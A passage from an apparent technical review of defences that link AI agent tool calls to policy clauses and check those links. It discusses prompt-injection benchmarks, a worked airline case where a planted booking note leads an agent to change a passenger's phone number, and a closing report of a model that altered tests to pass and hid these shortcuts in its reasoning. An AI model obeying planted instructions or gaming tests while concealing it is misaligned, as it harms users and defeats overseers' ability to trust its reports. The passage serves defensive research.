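| SARA, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 15.8, 0.1 | 72.5, 66.7 |
| | AgentDyn (plans that change during the task) | 16.1, 0.2 | 65.0, 56.0 |
| SARA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | AgentDojo | 33.3, 0.6 | 87.7, 81.2 |
| | AgentDyn | 30.9, 0.6 | 79.0, 67.1 |

The drop in clean tasks solved was smaller with ToolFence than with SARA, but the two were tested on different agents and attacks, so the table doesn't show which is better. Both did much better on useful work than CaMeL, an older system that keeps untrusted data out of the agent's planning. In SARA's tests, CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks in three of the four settings but reduced the share of clean tasks solved by 16 to 40 percentage points.

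Much of ToolFence's protection came from checking individual arguments. When Li and colleagues removed these checks in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24%. They also tried a model that judged every call against the request, much like Task Shield. It let through 7% of attacks, nearly as few as ToolFence, but runs took 3.6 times as long as with no defence, compared with 1.8 times for ToolFence.

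SARA's rule about reappearing values made a smaller difference. Without it, attack success on AgentDojo rose only from 0.06% to 0.65%, because few attacks depend on a value reappearing. Removing the history as a source of support did more harm to useful work, cutting the share of tasks completed under attack by 10 to 13 points.

The same tests included AttriGuard, which blocks a call if untrusted text seems to have caused it. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, AttriGuard let through 1.0% of attacks and the agent solved 47% of clean tasks, compared with 0.2% and 56% for SARA. Blocking calls on this basis worked less well, probably because users often want an agent to act on what it reads.

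Li and colleagues also measured wrong approvals directly. They collected 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate calls, and the full set of ToolFence checks accepted five unauthorised calls and all the legitimate ones. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". ToolFence correctly traced the account to the user, and such a check can do no more than that. Similarly, an airline passenger deceived by a fraudster could ask for a harmful change herself.

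### Clauses as formal rules

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Given the rule and a record of the run, a program can decide whether the agent complied without consulting a model. In one of their examples, G means "always" and F means "eventually":

G(search → F cite)

Every search must eventually lead to a citation. The notation can also range over all the calls of one kind, and a programmer can add custom tests. Clause 27.2, which sends refunds to the recorded payment method, might become:

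∀ *r* ∈ refunds: PaidWith(booking(*r*), card(*r*))

Here PaidWith is true if an earlier read of the payment record returned that card for that booking. When the agent proposes the $340 refund, the program adds the call to the list of calls so far, collects every refund in the list and looks up the card. It finds the card ending 4417 in the payment record and allows the call. For any other card, the rule would fail and no later action by the agent could fix that, so the program would block the call.

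AgentLTL can't use a rule with "eventually" to stop an action. If the airline requires a confirmation after every refund, the program can't determine that the rule is broken while the agent might still send one. AgentLTL therefore checks such rules at the end of the run, when it can report an unfulfilled instruction.

The phone number change is harder to block with AgentLTL than with ToolFence, because ToolFence refuses any call that no capability covers, while AgentLTL allows any call that breaks no rule. The airline would therefore have to add a rule that every contact change needs a request from the passenger. But AgentLTL's record contains only tool calls and their results, not the conversation in which the passenger makes the request. Somebody would have to build a test that recognises the request, probably using a model again. A rule that the number must have appeared in a tool output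 wouldn't help, because the note containing the number was part of a tool output.

Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on twelve artificial procedures that each need two to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Their compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. They compared two kinds of block against runs without enforcement. "Block-and-warn" lets the agent insist by repeating the identical call, while "soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

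| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five of the seven models, and the share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points on average. The stricter block lowered compliance for three models because it ended runs early, leaving the remaining steps undone. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls, so testing only the final result would have missed most of its violations.

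A block in the middle of a procedure can also do harm. If the airline's agent has cancelled the booking and the program then blocks the refund, the passenger has neither a flight nor her money. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge the problem and say that whether to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a person depends on the use. Here, the airline could check the refund before it allows the cancellation.

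### Fixed rules with a model to read the conversation

Clause 3.2, on consent, and clause 22.4, on covered reasons, depend on what the passenger said, so a program can't check them from the tool calls alone.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between a model and fixed rules. The model answers set questions about the proposed call, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, choosing each answer from a fixed list. The rules then decide whether the call may run. Before deployment, a logic solver searches all combinations of answers for any that would break a stated safety requirement.

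For the refund, the model might answer that the passenger agreed to this change and that the card came from the payment record, and the rules would allow the refund. For the phone number, the correct answers are that she didn't ask for the change and that the number came from free text. The solver can confirm that no rule allows a contact change with those answers, but not that the model will give them.

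With ActGov, no attack succeeded on the AgentDojo test tasks with any of four agent models, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn. But ActGov sometimes greatly reduced the useful work agents did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 77% of clean AgentDyn tasks without a defence and 60% with ActGov. Only 8.6% of attacks on that model had succeeded without a defence, so this is a large loss to accept unless a successful attack would be very harmful.

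ActGov and the other gates on tool calls don't check what the agent does between those calls. If the agent wrongly tells the passenger that she can't have a refund and she gives up, the agent has made no write action, so a check on write actions doesn't detect the error. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can't guarantee that an agent follows a procedure unless the checker runs before every action that could be the first wrong step, including sending a message.

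PolicyGuide turns the policy into a workflow in advance. Before the agent answers each user message, a verifier model finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed and prompts the agent to do it. For the cancellation, the steps might be to identify the passenger, check the booking time, describe the changes and get her consent. If the agent tries a write action that the current step doesn't allow, such as the contact change, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

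Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-Bench, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts:

| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard (checks write actions only) | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.4 |
| Telecom | 19.3 | 20.2 | 61.4 |

The gain was large in telecom because the policy there consists largely of steps that the agent must take in order. The retail gains were not statistically significant. On airline tasks where the agent should refuse a change, PolicyGuard did slightly better, at 100% against 92%.

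Simulated users who lied to obtain forbidden changes to airline bookings succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20% with neither. But PolicyGuide intercepts only one forbidden write action per user message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. Kang and colleagues chose this limit so that a mistaken block wouldn't stop the conversation, and they suggest keeping the block in place where an operator needs stricter control. The airline should keep it in place for any tool that moves money or changes where security codes go.

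### When the judge makes the agent's mistake

A second model adds less protection if it goes wrong in the same cases as the agent. The chance that an unauthorised action gets through is

P(agent proposes it) × P(judge passes it | agent proposed it)

Suppose the agent proposes an unauthorised cancellation in one run in 100, and the judge approves 5% of these. An unauthorised cancellation then goes through in one run in 2,000. If the judge is the same model as the agent and misreads the list of covered reasons in the same way in 60% of these cases, the rate rises to one run in 167.

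Using the same model can still help, as PolicyGuide's results show. A fresh look at the conversation probably catches a forgotten step, such as asking for consent, but is less likely to catch a misreading of clause 22.4.

The designers mostly reply by limiting what the judge can read or decide. ToolFence's first model never receives tool outputs, and its reviewer was GPT-4.1-mini whichever model acted as the agent. SARA's Action Probe does read untrusted text, but it can only trigger a review, not grant permission. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model answering narrow questions has less room for error than one deciding whether an action is safe. That seems plausible for questions such as where a card number came from, but two models could easily give the same wrong answer to a narrow question such as "Does this reason count as illness?"

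### Routine work and exploratory work

The airline can list most of what its agent will need to do, but a programmer who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't, because each step depends on what the agent has just found. ActGov shows that rules can block legitimate work their writers hadn't anticipated. With rules developed on AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 10% of clean AgentDyn tasks, down from 77% with no defence. Rules developed on AgentDyn cut its success on AgentDojo from 88% to 22%. No attack succeeded in either case, but rules that block most legitimate work would be expected to block most attacks too.

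Zhang and colleagues reply that a strict system should behave this way on unfamiliar tasks, and that the rules need a broad enough set of examples first. This answer is reasonable for an airline with thousands of past conversations, but not for the programmer, whose next problem may resemble none of the examples.

ToolFence and SARA are designed to allow new steps. ToolFence's reviewer can add a capability during the run. Without the reviewer, the share of tasks completed under attack in the ASB test fell from 44% to 36%, below the 40% completed with no defence. SARA's contract limits the effects of the agent's actions without prescribing their order. Even so, SARA reduced the completion rate on clean tasks more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo with both models in the table. With Llama 3.3 70B, the rate on AgentDyn fell by 13 points.

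For exploratory work, it may be better to require a link only for actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside. The programmer's agent could read files and run tests freely within the project, but would need a governing instruction before it deleted a database or published new code. It would then make many smaller changes without a link, and anyone who wanted to know which instruction governed them would have to work it out from the log.

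## Recovering the links from a finished run

An airline may have thousands of logged runs from before it began linking actions to instructions, and some bad actions will get past even a strict check. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that when a guardrail fails to stop a decision, someone still has to explain that decision.

Suppose the airline logged the cancellation in full but made no links during the run. A person could compare the log with the policy and work out which clause governed each action. Researchers have tried to get models to do this.

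### One action, several questions

Some methods, such as the influence scores that Qian and colleagues calculate, give the same answer whatever the reviewer wants to know. The benchmark *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives each action one primary cause and, where one exists, a chain of later steps. In one of its examples, an agent finishes the user's task despite an instruction planted in a tool output. The primary cause is the user's request, and the planted text counts as a distractor.

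An action's governing clause and its values can come from different places, so Liu and colleagues give their program a question in plain language, along with the action and the history before it. The program returns the clause or step where the basis for the action first took effect, called the source, and the intermediate steps that carried that basis forward. If the question is which policy requirement governed the cancellation, the source might be clause 3.2, and the intermediate steps would be the agent's request for consent and the passenger's yes. The source is the passenger's profile if the question is where the booking number came from.

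The test questions cover 1,085 runs from τ²-Bench and AgentDojo, so the customers are simulated but the agents' actions are real model output. A typical action comes after 23 steps, 19 of which are irrelevant to the question. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people reviewed them. For policy questions, the program chooses between individual clauses, so someone must first split the policy into clauses, as the airline did.

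### How small models rank the history

The airline probably uses its agent's model through an API and can't look inside it. Liu and colleagues get around this by having three small open models, with two to three billion parameters each, read the log afterwards. Each model goes through these steps:

1. A template supplies an alternative to the action that leaves out whatever the question is about. For a policy question, the alternative is to defer the action and keep working on any preconditions. For a question about a value, it is to do something that doesn't commit to that value.
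2. The model reads the history and then the two options, labelled A and B, as possible next actions. The program subtracts the model's score for the alternative from its score for the real action. It does this again with the labels swapped and averages the two results.
3. The program calculates how much a small change to each token in the history would change that average. This is the token's gradient.
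4. It gives extra weight to tokens that resemble the words of the question.
5. It adds up the weights within each step or clause and ranks the totals.

If *g* is the size of a token's gradient and *R* its similarity to the question, the token's weight is

*w* = *g* × exp(*R*/τ)

and a step with *n* tokens scores

(sum of its token weights) / √*n*

The division keeps long steps from scoring highest just because they are long. The setting τ controls how strongly similarity affects a token's weight. A token whose similarity is 0.2 higher gets about seven times the weight when τ is 0.1, the value for two of the models, but only 1.2 times the weight when τ is 1, the value for the third.

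The gradient alone tends to pick out text that would matter to almost any action, such as formatting. Asking about a specific alternative improved the source ranking by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and the similarity weighting added another 0.5 to 7 points.

If all three models rank the same source first, the program accepts it. The models agreed in this way on 38% of the test questions, and their shared answer was right 77% of the time. Otherwise a slightly larger model, the resolver, chooses among the candidates that at least one of the three ranked in its top three. Its instructions are to prefer text that established something over text that repeats it or carries it out. The right source was on this shortlist in 80% of cases, and the resolver picked it in 57%.

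The small models don't have to behave like the agent's own model to rank the sources well. In a test on runs by an open model, some small models ranked the sources better than the open model did, even though they were worse at reproducing its actions. This is convenient for the airline, but it is another sign that the links describe the log and not what caused the agent to act.

### Better with clauses than with values

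Liu and colleagues compared their method with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tried, on 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each found the right source, in per cent:

| Question | Example at the airline | Small models with resolver | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy clause | Which clause governed the cancellation? | 85.9 | 54.3 |
| Origin of a value | Where did the phone number come from? | 36.5 | 67.7 |
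| Effect of an earlier failure | Why did the agent look up the passenger twice? | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Unsafe action | What led the agent to change the contact record? | 94.8 | 98.8 |
| All questions | | 64.5 | 60.4 |

On policy questions, Sonnet often chose a broad statement of what the agent is for. In one retail run, the agent confirmed a customer's new address and then saved it. The correct source was the clause requiring explicit confirmation before any database update, but Sonnet picked the policy's opening line, which begins "As a retail agent, you can help users". That line would fit almost any action, so a link to it has the same defect as a link to the airline's imagined clause 41.

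Differences in the prompts may explain part of this gap. Sonnet was told to pick the earliest candidate that committed the agent to the action, and the opening line is the earliest clause. The small models' template refers to policy preconditions, which fairly describes a confirmation clause. Sonnet might do better with a more specific prompt, and so might the stronger models released since.

The small models did badly on values mainly because they chose a later mention over the first one, which accounts for 73% of their value errors. In a typical case, they traced the postcode to the order update instead of the original lookup. Neither the gradient nor the similarity score reflects which mention came first. All three models have this weakness, so they can agree on the wrong mention. When the researchers ignored agreement and always used the resolver, accuracy on values rose from 36.5% to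 45.1%. A longer shortlist raised it to 51.5%, still well below Sonnet's.

The airline could use a different method for each kind of question. If the small models had answered the questions about policy and failures, and Sonnet the other two kinds, about 73% of the answers would have been right. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it depends on choosing the better method after seeing the results. The small models took about seven seconds per question and Sonnet took about 14, so speed is no obstacle to using both.

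For a value copied exactly, a text search for its first appearance is simpler still, but the first appearance isn't always the right answer. In one airline run, a passenger asks to cancel two bookings and learns that one can't be cancelled for a refund. She then tells the agent to upgrade that booking to economy and cancel it afterwards. A search for the booking number would stop at her first message, but the benchmark traces the number and cabin in the upgrade call to her later message, where the two first appear together.

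### When no clause is the right answer

Every question in the benchmark has exactly one correct source. Sonnet's prompt stated this and required it to choose one, and a ranking always has something in first place. So if the airline asked which clause governed the new phone number, either method would name one, which might well be 3.2, the clause the agent broke, or a general line about helping passengers. The score of 85.9% does not measure how often the method would produce a false link for an untraced action, and the airline most needs to find those actions. Researchers could measure this by deleting the governing clause from a policy, allowing "none" as an answer and asking again.

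Linking each action to a single source also hides any other clauses that govern it. For a cancellation almost the same as the airline's, the benchmark accepts only the confirmation clause, not the rule that lets passengers cancel recent bookings. If the agent had cancelled a month-old booking after getting confirmation, the link to the confirmation clause would look just as correct.

The airline should therefore ask which clause allows each write action and which clauses set conditions on it. The general method permits several sources and new kinds of question, but someone would have to write and test a suitable alternative for each kind. For the first question, the alternative might be to refuse because no rule allows the action.

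Reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 items (17.6%) because each had a plausible alternative source, then discussed each item and settled on one answer. Without the flagged items, the small models' overall lead over Sonnet shrinks from 4.0 to 2.5 percentage points. If the four kinds of question are also weighted equally, Sonnet is slightly ahead, at 66.4% to 65.0%. The overall ranking is therefore fragile, but the differences on clauses and values are much larger.

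Asking what led to an action can partly make up for the missing "none". For the phone number, the answer should be the note in the booking file, and a reviewer who sees a free-text note beside a clause about consent has good reason to look closer. Both methods scored very well on such questions, but all of the questions came from AgentDojo, where the planted instructions are blatant. In one run, a file contains a genuine change of address followed by an instruction to transfer money "before solving the original task". The airline's note, by contrast, looks like routine record-keeping. The airline would also have to ask the question about every write action, since it wouldn't know beforehand which ones are unsafe.

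### Recovering links between requirements and code

Software engineers have worked on a similar problem for much longer, because code often arrives without links to its requirements. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using GPT-5 to recover these links in three Java projects. One project, a tourism system called eTour, has 58 use cases and 116 code files, so there are 6,728 possible pairs, of which 308 are true links. True links are probably just as rare among the airline's 1,440 pairs of tool call and clause, since most clauses have nothing to do with any given call.

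In the table, precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds. Both are averages over the three projects, in per cent:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Links proposed for eTour | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 20 similar files, then judge each | 43.6 | 42.3 | 314 | 169 |
| One agent reads all the code, cautious prompt | 43.5 | 50.4 | 336 | 188 |
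| One agent reads all the code, broad prompt | 17.8 | 80.9 | 1,141 | 269 |
| The same, followed by a critic and a revision | 26.9 | 66.5 | 659 | 239 |
| Two agents debate and a third decides | 24.5 | 71.0 | 797 | 257 |

Retrieval loses links because its first stage selects files by similar wording, and the model never receives the files that stage leaves out. In one eTour use case, a tourist leaves feedback about a site. Six files implement it, but one of them never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments. In another, only 30 of the 281 lines deal with the relevant check. The single agent with the cautious prompt read all the code and still missed both files.

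An airline's policy is short enough for a model to read in full, so the retrieval stage isn't needed. But the policy and the tool call are still worded differently. Clause 27.2 refers to "the payment method recorded for the booking", while the tool call contains only a card number.

The broad prompt adds one instruction to the cautious prompt, to find as many links as possible and "prefer false positives over false negatives". This instruction raised recall from 50% to 81% but cut precision by more than half. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, instead made their prompts stricter. They used older models to link requirements to design elements, test cases, diagrams and regulations, and their first prompts produced too many links. One model linked a requirement about loading memory in stages to a description of how the software starts up, because it treated almost any relationship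 as a link. When the researchers asked whether the design "directly" fulfils the requirement, precision rose from 38% to 49% with no loss of recall. But the same word in a later prompt made a small Llama model reject nearly every pair.

Linking requirements to regulations is perhaps the TraceLLM task closest to linking actions to policy clauses. With a refined prompt and two worked examples, TraceLLM found 84% of the true links, but only 41% of the links it proposed were correct. Alturayeif and colleagues suggest that people review the proposed links.

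Both groups rightly care more about recall than precision, because an engineer can reject a false link but may never discover a missing one. Precision matters more when searching for untraced actions. A false link between the phone number and some clause about customer service makes an unauthorised action look authorised, whereas a missed link for the refund only makes a reviewer check a legitimate action. A method tuned to find every link between requirements and code is therefore poorly suited to finding actions that have no link. The airline would do better to use a cautious prompt when it starts from the actions, and the broad one when it looks for clauses that might have applied.

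### Links written as the work is done

The alternative to recovering links afterwards is for whoever makes a thing to record what it is for. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RADIANT, a system that does this for engineering models. An engineer writes the requirements, and groups of agents turn them into a list of concepts, a modelling language, a system model and a state machine, which describes how the system moves between modes. At each stage, one agent is assigned to link the requirements to the new elements.

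The main test used an underwater vehicle with a safety controller. One requirement sets the conditions under which the controller takes over from the operator, such as a speed below 0.1 metres per second and no obstacle nearby. Wei and colleagues ran the system ten times with each of three models. The links from requirements to the state machine's 18 transitions matched the experts' links exactly, giving an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 1.00. When the researchers changed one requirement at a time, the links led to the affected transition in all 180 trials per model.

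That looks far better than recovery, but the engineers had written one requirement for each transition, so there was little to get wrong. Links to the concepts, where the match is looser, scored between 0.53 and 0.72. TraceLLM's precision and recall give F1 scores of 0.54 to 0.84 for links recovered afterwards. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that even for agent runs the field has no agreed definitions for such measures. Still, from these scores, splitting the specification finely seems to matter at least as much as when somebody makes the link.

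Links made at creation can also be incomplete or broken. With two of the language models, a third of the behaviour requirements had no link, because the agent linked transitions but not variables, constants or states. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27% of the behaviour links pointed to something that wasn't in the generated model. The researchers themselves were the experts who made the reference links, and they measured accuracy on only one vehicle.

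In the airline example, the equivalent is for the agent to cite a clause with each tool call. RADIANT gives some reason to expect good citations for a rule as narrow as 27.2, but little evidence on whether an agent would admit when it has no clause to cite.

### A report arranged by requirement

A list of links for each action is awkward for a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent did everything it should. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) instead organizes its report by numbered requirements. A model splits the user's request into requirements and goes through the log step by step, recording for each requirement whether the agent treats it as settled in its next action and whether the log contains evidence that it is. Each "satisfied" verdict must point to a specific log entry, and an ordinary program rejects pointers to entries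 that don't exist or are of the wrong kind.

The program then combines these answers into one of eight labels. For a requirement to establish that the booking is less than 24 hours old, four of them would mean:

| Label | What happened at the airline |
|---|---|
| Externally Grounded | The booking file shows the time, and the agent goes on to cancel |
| Self Grounded | The agent writes that the booking is recent and cancels without opening the file |
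| Ungrounded | The agent cancels with no evidence of the booking time |
| Missed External Evidence | The file shows the time, but the agent carries on as if it didn't know |

Vineis and colleagues count "Self Grounded" as consistent behaviour because the agent's own text supports the action. The airline should treat this label as a fault, since an agent can write that a booking is recent without checking.

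People prepared reference reports for 32 runs. To score on a requirement at a given step, a generated report had to get everything right, including the evidence it pointed to. The structured method scored 0.816 on average, compared with 0.061 when the same model filled in the whole report at once. When the model was asked for a plain explanation of the run instead, people judged 46% of the explanations unfaithful to the log, though most seemed reasonably complete.

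All the runs involved answering questions, with no refunds or deletions. The method did better with logs that recorded tool calls, scoring 0.904 and 0.842 on two agents with such logs, but 0.644 on a third whose logs mostly contained its reasoning.

This format takes its requirements only from the user's request, so to use it the airline would have to add the policy clauses that applied. The report would then make an unfulfilled instruction easy to see. If the agent never asked for consent, for example, clause 3.1 would stay open to the end. But the change of phone number serves no requirement, so it would appear among the steps without a label of its own. The airline would still need a separate list of write actions, with a clause or the word "none" beside each.

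## Checking that the links are complete and true

A list of write actions with a clause or "none" beside each is only as good as the model or person that filled it in. A reviewer who wants to rely on it can work through five steps:

1. List the untraced actions.
2. List the unfulfilled instructions.
3. Look for clauses that attract too many links.
4. Judge a sample of the links without seeing the proposed answers.
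5. Report the results, including anything the record couldn't settle.

The reviewer has to look for missing links before sampling the existing ones, because a sample of existing links can't reveal which are missing.

### Gaps in the airline's run

The reviewer first compares the number of write actions the harness logged with the number of entries for them in the link record. In the cancellation run, both numbers are four. If the record had only three entries, the reviewer would have to complete it before going on.

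Three entries contain a clause that requires or allows the action. The cancellation (call 9) falls under 22.1 and the refund (call 10) under 27.1. Suppose the airline also has a clause 30.1, which requires a written confirmation after every refund. This clause covers the message (call 11). The entry for the contact record (call 12) is "none", so the run has one untraced action.

To find unfulfilled instructions, the reviewer goes through the policy. Most of the 120 clauses drop out because they concern baggage, upgrades and so on. The reviewer should note a reason for excluding each one, so that a second person can check the exclusions. These remain, together with the passenger's two requests:

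| Clause | What the run shows | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2: cancel and refund | Calls 9 and 10 | Fulfilled |
| 3.1: tell the passenger what will change | The agent described the cancellation and the refund, but not the contact change | Missed once |
| 3.2: no change without a yes to that change | She said yes to the cancellation and the refund only | Broken once |
| 22.1: may cancel within 24 hours | The booking file shows a booking made that morning | Condition met |
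| 22.5: no cancelling on other grounds | The cancellation fell under 22.1 | Respected |
| 27.1: may refund after a permitted cancellation | Call 10 followed call 9 | Condition met |
| 27.2: refund to the recorded payment method | The card ending 4417 is in the payment record | Fulfilled |
| 30.1: confirm every refund in writing | Call 11 | Fulfilled |

A reviewer has to check a clause like 3.1 separately for each action it covers. Here, the agent changed three records but told the passenger about only two. A reviewer who asks just once, for the whole run, whether the agent told the passenger about the changes will find the message describing those two and may mark the clause as met.

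### Clauses with too many links

Reviewing a month of runs can reveal a fault that doesn't show in a single run. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 linked actions to a general policy statement. Any one of these links might look acceptable, but counting them would show that the same clause recurs throughout.

Suppose the refund tool ran 2,000 times last month and 2,300 actions link to clause 27.1. At least 300 of the links are wrong, because the clause allows only refunds. A script can make this comparison for every clause that applies to only one tool. For broader clauses, the reviewer can count the tools whose actions link to each one. If refunds, seat changes and contact updates all link to a line about helping passengers, that line probably isn't the reason for any of them.

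A high number of links to one clause doesn't alone prove a fault. Clause 3.2 sets a condition on every change to a record, so it should have as many links as there were changes. Having no links can also be a warning sign. If the agent cancelled 150 trips on insurance grounds and there are no links to clause 22.4, whoever made the links has been linking those cancellations to something else.

### How many errors to expect

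The accuracy figures for recovered policy links, 85.9% for the small models and 54.3% for Sonnet, sound less impressive as counts of errors. The cancellation run has three write actions that a correct method would link to a clause. If each link has the same chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is the accuracy cubed:

| Accuracy per link | Wrong links in 1,000 | Runs with all three links right |
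|---|---|---|
| 54.3% | 457 | 16% |
| 85.9% | 141 | 63% |
| 99% | 10 | 97% |

Errors probably aren't independent, since a model that misreads one part of a policy may also misread the part next to it. At the middle accuracy, 86% of runs would be right if errors always occurred together, and 58% if no run had more than one error. Either way, the airline would need to check the links for a single run before giving them to a customer or a regulator.

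A small sample is enough to reveal a method this poor. At 85.9% accuracy, 20 randomly chosen links will include at least one error about 95% of the time. Showing that a method is good takes a larger sample. By the same arithmetic as for clean runs, if reviewers find no errors in 300 sampled links, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming they catch every wrong link in the sample. If they miss one in five, the same result only shows that the rate is below about 1.2%.

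A bigger problem is that a random sample can miss rare links. If contact changes account for one link in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. The airline should therefore draw a separate sample for each tool that can do serious harm.

Even that won't measure how often the method invents a clause for an unauthorised action, because such actions should be rare. The airline can create test cases by taking logged actions and removing the clauses that allowed them from a copy of the policy. It then runs the linking method again, and the correct answer for each action is "none". To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the airline would need about 300 of these cases with no invented clauses.

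### Judging the sample blind

In a blind review, the reviewer gets the action, the history before it and the policy, but not the proposed link. The reviewer chooses the clauses that allow the action and those that set conditions on it, or answers "none". A second reviewer does the same separately, and no one compares their answers with the link record until both have finished.

This is slower than asking people to approve existing links, but approval is a weak test. In Liu and colleagues' work, two reviewers checked whether proposed sources were correct, and their judgments matched on 97.2% of the 109 questions they both reviewed. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues had three outside annotators judge which pieces of context could properly determine an agent's choice of tool or a value in the call. The annotators saw neither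 the original labels nor each other's. They agreed exactly on 67% of 2,400 labels, and on 85% once the researchers reduced the four possible labels to two. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61 with four labels and 0.63 with two.

Choosing among four labels is harder than approving an answer, so blinding explains only part of the difference. Two reviewers who each approved 90% of links at random would agree 82% of the time, so 97.2% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The annotators' majority verdict matched the researchers' labels in only 79% of cases. If an airline treats one employee's answers as the truth, it will count some of that employee's mistakes as errors by the linking method, and some of the method's errors as correct.

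Disagreements are useful in themselves. If two careful reviewers keep choosing different clauses for the same kind of cancellation, the policy probably needs rewording.

### What to report

The report should keep the different kinds of failure apart. For the cancellation run and that month's sample, it might contain the following, with invented figures for the sample:

- Write actions logged: 4. Entries in the link record: 4.
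- Untraced: call 12, a change to a contact record.
- Missed or broken: clauses 3.1 and 3.2, both at call 12.
- Clauses that the record couldn't decide: none.
- Links judged blind: 300, of which 2 were wrong. The true rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence.
- Planted actions with no clause: 300, of which 9 received one anyway. The true rate is below about 5.2%.

The last line matters more than a summary such as "more than 99% of links correct", because it suggests that several in every hundred unauthorised actions would be linked to a clause and look authorised. The report also needs the coverage measures for the log, because even a perfect set of links can't account for actions the log missed.

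### A link can fit without being true

All of these checks establish whether a clause fits an action, but the agent may still have acted for another reason. It might have refunded the card ending 4417 because the payment record named it, or because a note in the booking file mentioned the same card. A blind reviewer would choose clause 27.2 in both cases.

Liao and colleagues tested how far agents depend on sources that have no authority over a decision. They wrote 250 of the 450 tasks in their July 2026 audit and adapted the other 200 from existing benchmarks. In each task, the agent must choose its next action, and the context makes only one choice correct. The researchers added one statement to the context and marked it as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one, keeping its wording and position the same.

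In one task, the correct action is to exchange some items. A supporting statement confirms that the customer asked for an exchange, while a competing statement says to cancel the order instead. If a model ignored untrusted sources completely, an untrusted competing statement would have no effect.

In five open-weight models, a statement's source marker affected which tool or value the model chose. Changing only the marker changed the choice in 5.4% of the comparisons with a competing statement and 1.7% of those with a supporting one. Most of the changes were improvements. When the marker on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

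The models did not fully disregard competing statements marked as untrusted. Such a statement still reduced their support for the correct choice about half as much as the same statement marked as trusted. The models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time with no added statement and 9.5% of the time with an untrusted competing one.

In another part of the audit, the researchers removed one legitimate piece of evidence and left the unauthorised material in place. In one baggage task, the user currently authorises two bags, while an out-of-date preference is for four. With everything in the context, the model Qwen3-4B chose two. Without the current authorisation it chose four, and when the researchers removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. The model's first answer was correct, and a link to the user's authorisation would have passed any review, but that link would not have revealed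 that the old preference could change the answer if the authorisation were missing.

In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the choice was right with the full context, wrong without one legitimate item, and right again without the unauthorised items. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models. The researchers removed all the unauthorised items together, so this pattern doesn't show which of them was responsible.

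The tasks deliberately mix authorised and unauthorised material, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The tasks also identified the source only by a label in the text, whereas the airline's agent receives its notes through a tool. The models were fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The airline can use the method on a few of its sampled links. It replays the run up to the refund with one thing changed. If it reorders the payment methods in the file and the agent still picks the right card, the agent probably wasn't just taking the first one. If it makes the payment record fail to load, the agent should stop or ask, and not use a card number from a note.

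A clearer prompt may also help. When Liao and colleagues told the models which sources had authority, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement present fell from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral's fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite didn't improve.

### When the written reasons become less honest

Training can make an agent's written reasoning less informative about why it acted, which matters because reading that reasoning seems to take less work than running replays. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that it passes. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to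 36.4%.

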